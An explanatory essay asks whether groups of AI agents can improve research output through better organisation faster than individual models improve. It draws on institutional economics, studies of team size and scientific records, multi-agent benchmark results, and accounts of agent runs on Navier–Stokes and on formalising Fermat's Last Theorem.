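# Could populations of AI agents develop research institutions faster than individual capability grows?

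## What the question asks, and what a stranger needs to know first

A research institution is a lasting set of rules and roles for producing, recording, checking or funding research. Familiar examples are journals, laboratories and grant systems, which let a community of scientists find out and remember far more than any member could alone. AI agents are language models that can carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies and universities now run them in groups on research problems, some with half a dozen members and some with thousands. According to *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026), most current systems organise one project at a time or leave the population unorganised.

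A group of AI agents can get better at research in two ways. Its operators can switch to a newer model, so that each agent can do more by itself. The operators or the agents can also keep the same models and change how the group is organised, such as who does which part of the work, what the group writes down, who checks the work, and which projects get computing power. The question is whether better organisation, with the same models, can raise what a group achieves faster than new models raise what one agent achieves.

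"Faster" makes this a question about growth rates, so a one-time gain from better organisation is not enough. Suppose a new division of labour doubles a group's output, and nobody then finds a second improvement of that size. New models that raise output by 50% a year would overtake that gain before the end of the second year. A fair comparison also holds the number of agents and the computation fixed. Ten times as many agents will usually get more done, but they also use ten times the computation, so the extra output is little evidence of how well they are organised.

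*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raising the collective intelligence of AI groups may be easier than raising the intelligence of individual models. It leaves open which problems this is true for, what form of organisation suits them, and whether a bigger group uses computation better or worse than a bigger model. Of the four routes to superhuman AI it considers, only scaling up models, data and computation has a past record to extrapolate from. This is probably due in part to how the field measures progress. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, point out that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, rate single models, and that companies build and advertise with those ratings in mind. As a result, there are years of measurements of single models but few measurements of groups.

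### Agents, instances and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Companies charge for their models by the token, so the number of tokens used is the closest measure of labor cost in agent research.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. The model produces an action, receives the result, and produces the next action. The harness is the program that runs this loop. It supplies the tools, instructions and any memory the agent has, and it limits what the agent can access. An instance is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model have the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Two agents with different names and jobs may well be instances of the same model.

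Lean is a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a proof as code and a computer checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author or even follow the argument. The reader still has to check that the theorem, as written in the code, means what the author intended. Lean matters for research by agents because it makes one kind of checking easy and reliable, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

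### Institutions and capability

The economist Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". They consist of formal rules, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. Scientific publishing has all three: a journal may require authors to deposit their data, researchers expect one another to review papers without pay, and someone who fabricates results may lose their job. North distinguishes institutions from organisations, which are groups of people who pursue some purpose within the rules. A laboratory competing for a grant is an organisation, but the standing roles and procedures inside it are rules, and these rules make it a research institution.

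North became interested in rules because of the work people must do to find out what they are getting from one another and make sure they get it. He estimated that the part of this work that passes through markets made up 45% of American gross national product in 1970. Scientists do similar work when they referee papers, write grant applications and progress reports, and read papers that turn out to be no use. Good institutions reduce this work, but bad ones can last because they suit the people with the power to change them.

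For agents, institutions must also be distinguished from instructions, which tell an agent what to do. Institutions, as Asaria and colleagues put it, determine what is possible and worthwhile for it to do. For example, an operator can instruct a reviewing agent to judge independently. If the operator instead builds a system that withholds the other reviews until the agent has filed its own, independence no longer depends on the agent following an instruction.

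Individual capability is what one agent can do alone with a stated budget of time and computation. Collective capability is what a group of agents can do together under a given organisation, so the same agents can have a different collective capability for each way of organising them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, builds a research programme around placing matched populations of agents under different rules, keeping models, tasks and resources the same, and comparing what they produce. The comparison should cover discovery, accuracy, productivity and error correction, which need not improve together. For example, a group could double its papers while halving their reliability. Törnberg also separates collective capability from collective alignment, which is whether the group's activities keep to the purposes and limits humans have set.

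The definition of individual capability includes a budget because it is easy to mistakenly compare a group with a single agent that has much less computation. A hundred agents working for a day will often beat one agent working for a day, but it is more informative to compare them with one agent given all hundred agent-days of computation.

### Speed, quality and numbers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could outdo the human intellect. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that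 of any present cognitive system across many very general domains.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 definition includes groups but sets a standard well above any that exist. *Are Corporations Superintelligent*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the gap. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be split into tasks that individual people can do, but hiring more people does not give it superhuman speed.

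According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, a collective improves when someone adds more intellects or organises them better. Only organisation is at issue when the number of agents is fixed. The guide also argues that a single mind with comparable total speed should be able to do anything a group can do, at least as well, because a group has to divide its work and communicate, and none of its members runs faster than before. Groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

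Singer and Garzino Demo give a reason to doubt that last step. They think it is exceptionally difficult for one investigator to be both careful about accuracy and good at finding something new, because accuracy keeps an investigator near established results and the search for something new pulls away from them. A more practical reason is that anyone with enough money can start a thousand instances of an existing model, but nobody can now buy a model that thinks a thousand times faster.

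Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others, a conclusion that Wilks (2019), in a text for Gresham College, found odd. If something similar is true of agents, a well-organised group doing AI research would speed up the development of better models, so the growth of research institutions and the growth of individual capability would no longer be independent.

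The choice between one mind and many also affects what people count as a milestone. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes accounts that compare a machine with an isolated person from Bostrom's, which includes humanity's combined intellectual capability in the comparison. Genewein and colleagues make both kinds of comparison, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in their definition, must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They allow that an ASI might consist of millions of instances.

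Even for humans, it is unclear how much research would gain from better organisation. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that as the number of scientists grows, the capacity to read, recognise and fund their work does not grow in proportion. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, answered that the easy experiments had already been done. The first graphene paper needed a flake, a few wires and some low-temperature measurements. A few years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking several near-perfect sheets with wires in exact positions and then destroying the surface beneath them. A third participant observed that counts of discoveries are consistent with both explanations.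 Better institutions could enormously increase research output if the first commenter is right, but if the physicist is right, agents will run into the same harder problems however well they organise themselves.

### The working parts of scientific institutions

*SRG 4* summarises Bostrom as saying that connected groups of people become more capable through better communication, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and ways of pooling information. Science relies on a few mechanisms to do this. Division of labour lets a researcher learn one technique thoroughly and rely on others for the rest, though they must then hand work over and fit the pieces together. A shared record of papers, data and code keeps results available after the people who found them are gone. Review before publication and replication afterwards keep mistakes out of the work that others will build on.

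Research also needs a way to decide who works on what. In human science, grants, posts and credit for discoveries do this with incomplete knowledge, because what people know about promising questions is scattered among them and much is not yet known by anyone. This is also why it helps to keep different approaches alive. When nobody can tell in advance which approach will succeed, a field that puts everyone on the favourite loses much of its effort if the favourite is wrong.

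These mechanisms interfere with one another. Törnberg notes that sharing more information can weaken independent judgment and that stronger incentives can lead to superficial compliance. If a group improves its record so that every member sees every result immediately, its members may try fewer different approaches.

### How agents differ from human researchers

Singer and Garzino Demo hold that AI agents gain at least as much from working in groups as people do, with fewer of the drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that larger groups need more orchestration and bureaucracy, and that the benefits of adding agents may shrink quickly. The answer depends largely on which property of agents one considers.

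An operator can copy an agent together with its memory, so a group with one good specialist can immediately have fifty, without years of training. This clearly helps with division of labour, but it is a problem for any institution that relies on counting its members, because one operator could fill a committee with copies of the same agent. Törnberg points out that copying and replacement also weaken sanctions, because an agent that has broken a rule can return under another name.

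Agents can work in parallel on a scale that no laboratory could staff. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents generating hundreds of hypotheses in minutes and running thousands of experiments in hours, with human judgment needed at the end to assess what matters. Exploration becomes easier to organise, but checking and allocation become harder. Papers and grant proposals take people weeks to write, and human institutions have relied on that effort, largely without noticing, to limit how many they receive. In the system that Asaria and colleagues describe, an agent can write a proposal with almost no effort, and they list application fees, caps and early screening as possible ways to replace that limit.

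A shared record is more useful to AI agents because they read so fast. Current models can take in several books in seconds, according to Genewein and colleagues, so an agent joining a project could read its whole history before starting, which few human newcomers do. The same speed means that an early mistake in the record can reach every agent before anyone has tested it.

Operators can halt an agent, save its state and restart it later. This should make institutions easier to design, since an operator can run the same population again under a different rule. A human funder cannot repeat a decade with a different share of risky projects. But an agent that restarts without its saved state retains only what the harness or the group's records kept from its earlier work, so it will forget a promise to review someone's next paper unless that promise was recorded.

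Shared weights both help and hinder cooperation among agents more than anything else on the list. Instances of one model have the same vocabulary and habits, which should make it easier to work together, and they can pool what they learn in training as numerical updates. Bostrom expected copies to have well-aligned goals, and an institution needs less policing when its members have the same goals. But instances of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of ten reviewers misses a certain flaw one time in five. All ten will miss it about once in ten million cases if their mistakes are independent, but one time in five, the same as a single reviewer, if their mistakes are identical. Using different models helps less than one might hope, since Asaria and colleagues describe agents as starting out homogeneous even across model families. Checking and diversity of approach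 are therefore harder to secure among agents, and agreement among them is weaker evidence.

Human researchers have reputations, colleagues who will remember what they did, and future jobs to think about. North observed that repeated dealings among people who know one another restrain bad behaviour and reduce the need for costly contracts, while strangers need detailed terms and someone to enforce them. AI agents are strangers to one another by default. It helps that they have no career to advance by hiding a failed experiment, but they also have no reputation to lose if they fabricate results.

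Designers can supply what is missing. Asaria and colleagues give their lead researchers stable identities and a record that others can consult. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) groups successive agents into "lineages" with a common name, private notes and a continuing research identity. Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Designers will have to test whether a reputation restrains an agent as it restrains a person.

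The difference that matters most for speed is how easily the rules can change. North found that human institutions change overwhelmingly in small steps, because people have fitted their skills and arrangements to the existing rules and each additional change creates more losers to oppose it. Agents have no pensions or professional associations to defend, and their operators can write the rules in code, enforce them through the software that runs the agents, and replace them overnight. Norms and working habits may change more slowly, because rewriting the formal rules doesn't automatically change them. Törnberg warns that agents can develop informal conventions and hierarchies that strengthen the formal rules or get around them.

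## Dividing the work among many researchers

Division of labour raises productivity because people get better at the work they concentrate on. Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide work, since a small village cannot keep a full-time specialist busy. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the limit more often comes from the cost of coordinating specialists whose tasks depend on one another, and from how much general knowledge is available.

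In their model, each worker in a team of n specialists produces

B(H, n) − C(n)

where H is the stock of general knowledge, B is the output that specialisation makes possible and C is the cost of coordination. Both B and C rise with n. A larger team pays for as long as another specialist adds more to B than to C, and the best size is the point at which the two additions are equal. Cheaper coordination therefore makes larger teams worthwhile. More knowledge does too, because it gives specialists more to gain from concentrating. Becker and Murphy use historians as an example. Historians who each studied only a few years of the past would know those years better, but they would constantly have to consult the specialists in the years before and after.

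The work of coordinating a team can grow quickly as it gets larger. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950.

### The burden of knowledge and the size of teams

Science has come to depend more on divided labour with each generation, and *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) offers an explanation. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or learn a narrower part of the field, which makes them more dependent on colleagues. *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (Klein, 2009) quotes the main evidence, which is that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all rose over time in a large data set on inventors. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with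 deeper knowledge, although age at first invention hardly varied between fields. History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers* reports that over the twentieth century the average age at first patent rose by 6.57 years, and the average age at which future Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work rose by 5.83 years. Jones thinks the burden of knowledge helps explain why productivity growth did not speed up during the century even though far more people were doing research.

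A language model learns something of nearly every published field during training, and each instance starts work with all of that knowledge, so a group of agents has less need than a group of human researchers to divide a project by academic subject. Dividing the work can still help, because each agent takes one step at a time and several can finish sooner than one. A model can also attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent working through the details of one lemma may have no room for the rest of the proof. But agents that divide the work have to find out what the others have done, mostly by reading and writing text, which uses up tokens they need for the work.

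Team size also affects the kind of research people produce. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They measured how far each one displaced the work it built on. For a given paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. Its disruption score is

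D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A score near 1 means that later researchers cited the paper and stopped citing its predecessors, while a score near −1 means that they cited both together, as they tend to do when a paper extends an existing line of work.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, papers fell by 70 percentiles in disruption, software by 50 and patents by 30. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work than large teams, which built on recent successes. Citation patterns are an indirect measure of originality, and people choose their teams to suit their problems, so the data cannot prove that team size causes the difference. But most of the effect appeared when the same individuals moved between smaller and larger teams, so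 large teams probably don't just attract less original people.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, in four versions. Versions A and B state that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, while versions C and D state that it can break down when a smooth outside force drives it.

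In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 agents proved version C of the Navier–Stokes problem, and with it version D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The proof shows that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth external force, can form a shrinking and lengthening vortex that develops a singularity while the fluid's total energy stays finite. As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the proof does not cover a fluid without an external force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

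OpenAI's staff made the first division themselves. They began on 1 September with all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, split the agents into groups of various sizes, and gave each group a particular version of a problem. Agents could message only others in their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow stays smooth (versions A and B), and others tried to prove that it can break down (versions C and D). This way, no group had to switch from proving a statement to refuting it, which people can find hard after years of trying to prove it.

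The staff then changed the division of work as results came in. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that the equations can break down even without an external force. OpenAI had put this problem on a list of easier ones, and the result surprised its researchers. The staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

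The groups pursued different approaches for a while before anyone combined their findings. The staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick out the most useful insights from each group and write them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts. Combining findings this way limited the communication needed, since 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs, but someone merging their work only has to read a report from each group.

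The proof took 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, a public OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens for every message sent. If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each averaged about three an hour. The agents seem to have spent most of their effort working rather than talking, although OpenAI doesn't say how many messages each agent sent.

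It is harder to tell how much the size of the group mattered, because OpenAI does not report how smaller groups did on the same problem and the model improved during the run. The agents also relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two had built singular solutions by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their remaining difficulty was that the combined force was not smooth. The agents overcame this difficulty at a computing cost that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put at several million dollars. By Wu and colleagues' measure, this would probably count as developing an existing line of work, which large human teams tend to do.

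### Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including every step that a human author would skip. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to do this, which people expected to take years.

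Several of Anthropic's first attempts to have Claude agents work on Fermat failed, although a formal proof looks easy to divide. Such a proof consists of thousands of smaller theorems. Once somebody has stated one precisely, a researcher can use it without knowing how it was proved, or even before anyone has proved it, and Lean checks each piece when it is finished. In the failed attempts, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and repeated work.

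Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the problems with the obvious way to share such a project, which is to have many agents edit one set of files, each filling in a missing proof. A change to one lemma can force the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, even if its statement stays the same. The agents also interfere with one another because the parts they are editing are connected. Programmers often handle this by giving each person a separate copy and merging the changes later, but then all the work has to pass through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck in large groups of agents.

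Prove2Me, a platform that Chen and colleagues designed, keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proof. Nobody can alter a statement after publication, and different agents can submit different proofs of it. An agent that cannot prove a hard theorem directly can submit a sketch, which proves the theorem assuming that certain smaller statements are true. Those statements then become tasks for other agents. The platform records the links between all of them in a graph, so an agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on without remembering the whole project or asking the others what they are doing.

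Dozens of agents used this platform to finish the formalisation in 11 days in August 2026, and Anthropic published it in September. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote about six billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone is likely to read, and the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise, such as a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but people wrote none of the mathematics except the statement of the goal.

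Coordination still took effort in the run that Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes day by day. Before working on a statement, agents usually had others check that it was true, and they caught several false ones this way. Their estimates of difficulty were sometimes far off. On the fourth day, an agent checked a lemma that another had estimated would take a few days and found that its proof relied on a theorem estimated to take months. Estimates could also be too high. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and the agents finished it that night. If estimates are this unreliable, a group that divides work by estimated difficulty will waste some effort, although agents can switch tasks immediately.

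The second formalisation was an experiment with a much larger group. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to 1,000 agents running an early version of that model, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent was instructed to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment. When the researchers had put 100 agents on one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the runs.

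The team started with a good deal of material:

- the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones to prove, all stated in Lean, with a one-line description of each
- the definitions that those statements use
- 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
- Lean and its main mathematical library, a shared repository for finished proofs, and a database

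The agents used the database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. It served some of the same purposes as Prove2Me's graph, but the agents had to decide for themselves how to use it. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

The second team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time the first team had taken. It used roughly two billion output tokens, a third as many, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it also had a newer model, many more agents and part of the first team's work, so these savings do not isolate the effect of better organisation. The milestones may have mattered most. The lead could see from them where to divide the proof, which is one of the hardest decisions in a project of this kind, and the agents could trust the formal statements that came with them.

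Both runs produced a proof of a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the first result, though we learn a great deal about what formalisation can now do. In the Navier–Stokes run, agents proved something new, but much of the route to the proof was already known.

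### What happens when the computation is held fixed

None of these runs compared the group with one agent that had the same amount of computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on much smaller tasks. They tested a single agent against four ways of organising a team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
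- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets its members talk to each other.

The models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. All of them are now well behind the best models. The researchers kept the tools, instructions and total reasoning budget the same for the single agent and the teams. The table shows average scores and each team's change relative to the single agent.

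| Task | One agent | Best team result | Lowest team result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
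| Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all tasks and designs the average change was −0.3%, so with the same budget a team was about as likely to hurt as to help. The effect depended mostly on the structure of the task. In the financial task, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at the company's operations, and the orchestrator could combine what they found. A single agent had to do these one after another and explored each less thoroughly. In Minecraft, crafting an object required looking up a recipe, moving the materials and then making the object. A team gave the lookup to one agent and had a second check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary,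 and the messages between agents took up tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less as the single agent got better. In their model, adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination remains. On two of the benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases, although each case had only 20 tasks. The evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for an exact threshold. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle.

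Errors spread differently in the four designs. Kim and colleagues used the agents' token records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Relative to a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. The independent design was also a harsh test, because its program did not even take a vote. An orchestrator helped mainly by noticing when an agent had forgotten something already established. Such omissions made up 16% to 25% of errors at baseline and 8.3% in centralised teams. More communication did not always help. Misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks made up 1.8% of errors in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrid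 ones, whose rules were more complicated.

These numbers do not apply directly to the Fermat or Navier–Stokes runs. Kim and colleagues' trials used 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, and their largest teams had nine agents. The 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run wrote about two million tokens each. When the token budget is small and fixed, messages soon use so much of it that each agent has too little left to think with. Kim and colleagues put this limit at three or four agents. Agents in a large project can communicate much more before they reach that point.

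### Later tests with more agents and newer models

The closest thing to a replication of Kim and colleagues' study is Yang and Shi's *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026). It compared one agent with a centralised team of three on airline, retail and telecom customer service, using six models and about 7,950 conversations with a simulated customer. Under the same token limit, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the researchers' checks, and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 points lower in the main analysis. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a benefit. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

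Some of this was due to how this particular team was set up. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the specifications of the tools that another agent had to use, and only about a quarter of its orders to change the database were carried out exactly as written. But a conversation is also hard to divide, because only one agent can speak to the customer at a time and each reply depends on the last.

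Teams did better in *Agensh* (2026), where the limit was time rather than tokens. Each group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had six hours to work on five demanding tasks scored by automated tests. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one task, involving a document converter called pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Scores can therefore keep rising well past nine agents, but slowly. Between one agent and 128, the average score rose by about 6% per doubling of the group. The result fits Kim and colleagues' rule, since a single agent scored far below 45%.

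People who care mainly about speed may accept higher token use, but those who pay for each token may not. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied groups of agents building applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. In larger groups, each agent used more, and the total kept rising.

Other studies suggest that a single agent is not always the most efficient use of a budget either. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared debate and a combination of different models with asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. With comparable computation, repeated answers reached 68.7% accuracy, debate 70.0% and the combination 71.4%. These gains are small, but they suggest that teams don't do better only because they use more computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026)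 followed agents over budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but each extra token helped less as a session went on, and eventually starting new, independent sessions worked better than continuing the old one. Dividing work this way needs almost no coordination beyond a method of choosing the best result.

### Which research splits well

Research is easiest to divide when someone can describe a piece of it precisely enough for another researcher to work on it without knowing the rest, and when it is easy to check whether the finished piece fits. Formal mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Verified software, where a program comes with a proof that it does what it should, is similar. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested a system that breaks such work into smaller goals for several agents. Up to about 1,200 model calls, giving one copy of the system more computation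 worked better than starting a second copy. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, this held only up to about 22 calls.

Research also divides well when there are many separate leads to follow and nobody has to combine them until the end. The financial analysts in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, had separate sources to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August 2026 a Claude model working on the Riemann hypothesis produced more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. It raised the share of zeros proven to lie where the hypothesis puts them from about 42% to more than 66%, though it did not prove the hypothesis. Literature surveys and searches through many possible designs or materials probably divide well too, as long as the group has a good way of recognising success.

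Splitting work among agents tends to fail when each step depends on the result of the previous one. The Minecraft tasks are a simple case, and a long derivation or a series of experiments can have the same structure. A laboratory may be able to run several such series in parallel, but adding agents to any one of them will do little to speed it up. Work is also hard to divide when its parts keep changing, because everyone who relied on an old version has to adjust. A group trying to settle on a new concept or decide what question to ask may have to revise everything several times before it has stable parts to assign.

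It therefore matters who works out how to divide the problem. The second Fermat team received 59 milestones. The first had to find many of its own, but it followed a published account of Wiles's argument. In the Navier–Stokes run, the staff chose the versions and decided when to merge the findings, and human mathematicians had already identified the main obstacle. There is much less evidence about large groups of agents working on problems that nobody yet knows how to divide. The Euler result, which surprised OpenAI's researchers, came from about a hundred agents. This is consistent with small teams being better at unexpected work, but these agents also had the easier problem.

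## Keeping a shared record that others can build on

When OpenAI's staff gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, those agents could start from a result that others had spent about 50 hours finding. Similarly, journals and archives let anyone in a field look up a published result instead of finding it again. Failed attempts are also worth recording because the record can keep others from repeating them, although human journals publish few of them.

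Suppose n groups all need the same result. Finding it costs c, and writing it up costs w. Locating it in the record, reading it and deciding whether to trust it costs r. Without a record, the groups spend nc between them. With one, they spend c + w + (n − 1)r, so the record saves

(n − 1)(c − r) − w

The amount of work saved grows with the number of groups that use the result, so a record is most valuable to a large population. Nothing is saved if reading a result takes as much work as rediscovering it. Agents read quickly, which lowers r, but they also work quickly, which lowers c. An agent that can prove a routine lemma in a minute may do better to prove it again than to search thousands of files for it.

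This calculation leaves out results that make other results possible. If agents can keep using old results to produce new ones that were previously beyond them, their output can continue to grow without any change in the models.

### What scientists lost when foreign journals stopped arriving

It is hard to measure how much scientists gain from reading other people's work, because the best scientists may both read more and discover more. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) estimates the effect using the First World War, which took access away from good and bad scientists alike. The war divided most of the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the division by boycotting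 their Central colleagues. Both sides stood to lose access to important research, since German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, British scientists 20% and French scientists 15%.

Iaria and colleagues first checked that the flow of knowledge had slowed. In 160 leading journals, the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%, relative to work from home. Scientists probably cited this work less because they hadn't seen it, rather than because they refused to cite an enemy, since citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately.

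The next step was to compare fields that had depended on foreign research with fields that had depended on research at home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on leading work from abroad, while American biologists had relied on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations. Their paper titles introduced fewer new scientific words, such as "isotope" and "hormone", and fewer of those words later appeared in American patents.

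War disrupts research in many other ways, but the results held when the researchers allowed for changes affecting a whole camp or field in a given year, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate.

Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times more among scientists of above-median productivity than among the rest, though they also had more output to lose. If agents are similar, better models will gain more from a good record. Kim and colleagues found the opposite for teams, which helped less as the single agent got stronger.

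### Sharing materials as well as papers

A biologist who wants to build on a published finding may need the same cells or strain of bacteria. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which certify such materials and supply them to other laboratories. MIT News describes these government-funded centres as "living libraries".

Articles whose materials are in a centre might attract more citations simply because scientists deposit their most important materials. But materials often reached a centre long after the article about them had appeared, for reasons unrelated to the materials. Furman and Stern used these delays to separate the effect of the deposit from this selection, by comparing the same article's citations before and after its materials became available.

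The method, called difference-in-differences, also uses comparison articles to account for the normal rise and fall of citations over time. If D is an article's annual citations when its materials are deposited and N is the figure for comparison articles, the estimated effect is

(D after − D before) − (N after − N before)

Suppose an article goes from ten citations a year to twelve after the deposit, while comparable articles go from ten to seven. The estimated effect is five citations a year, although the article gained only two.

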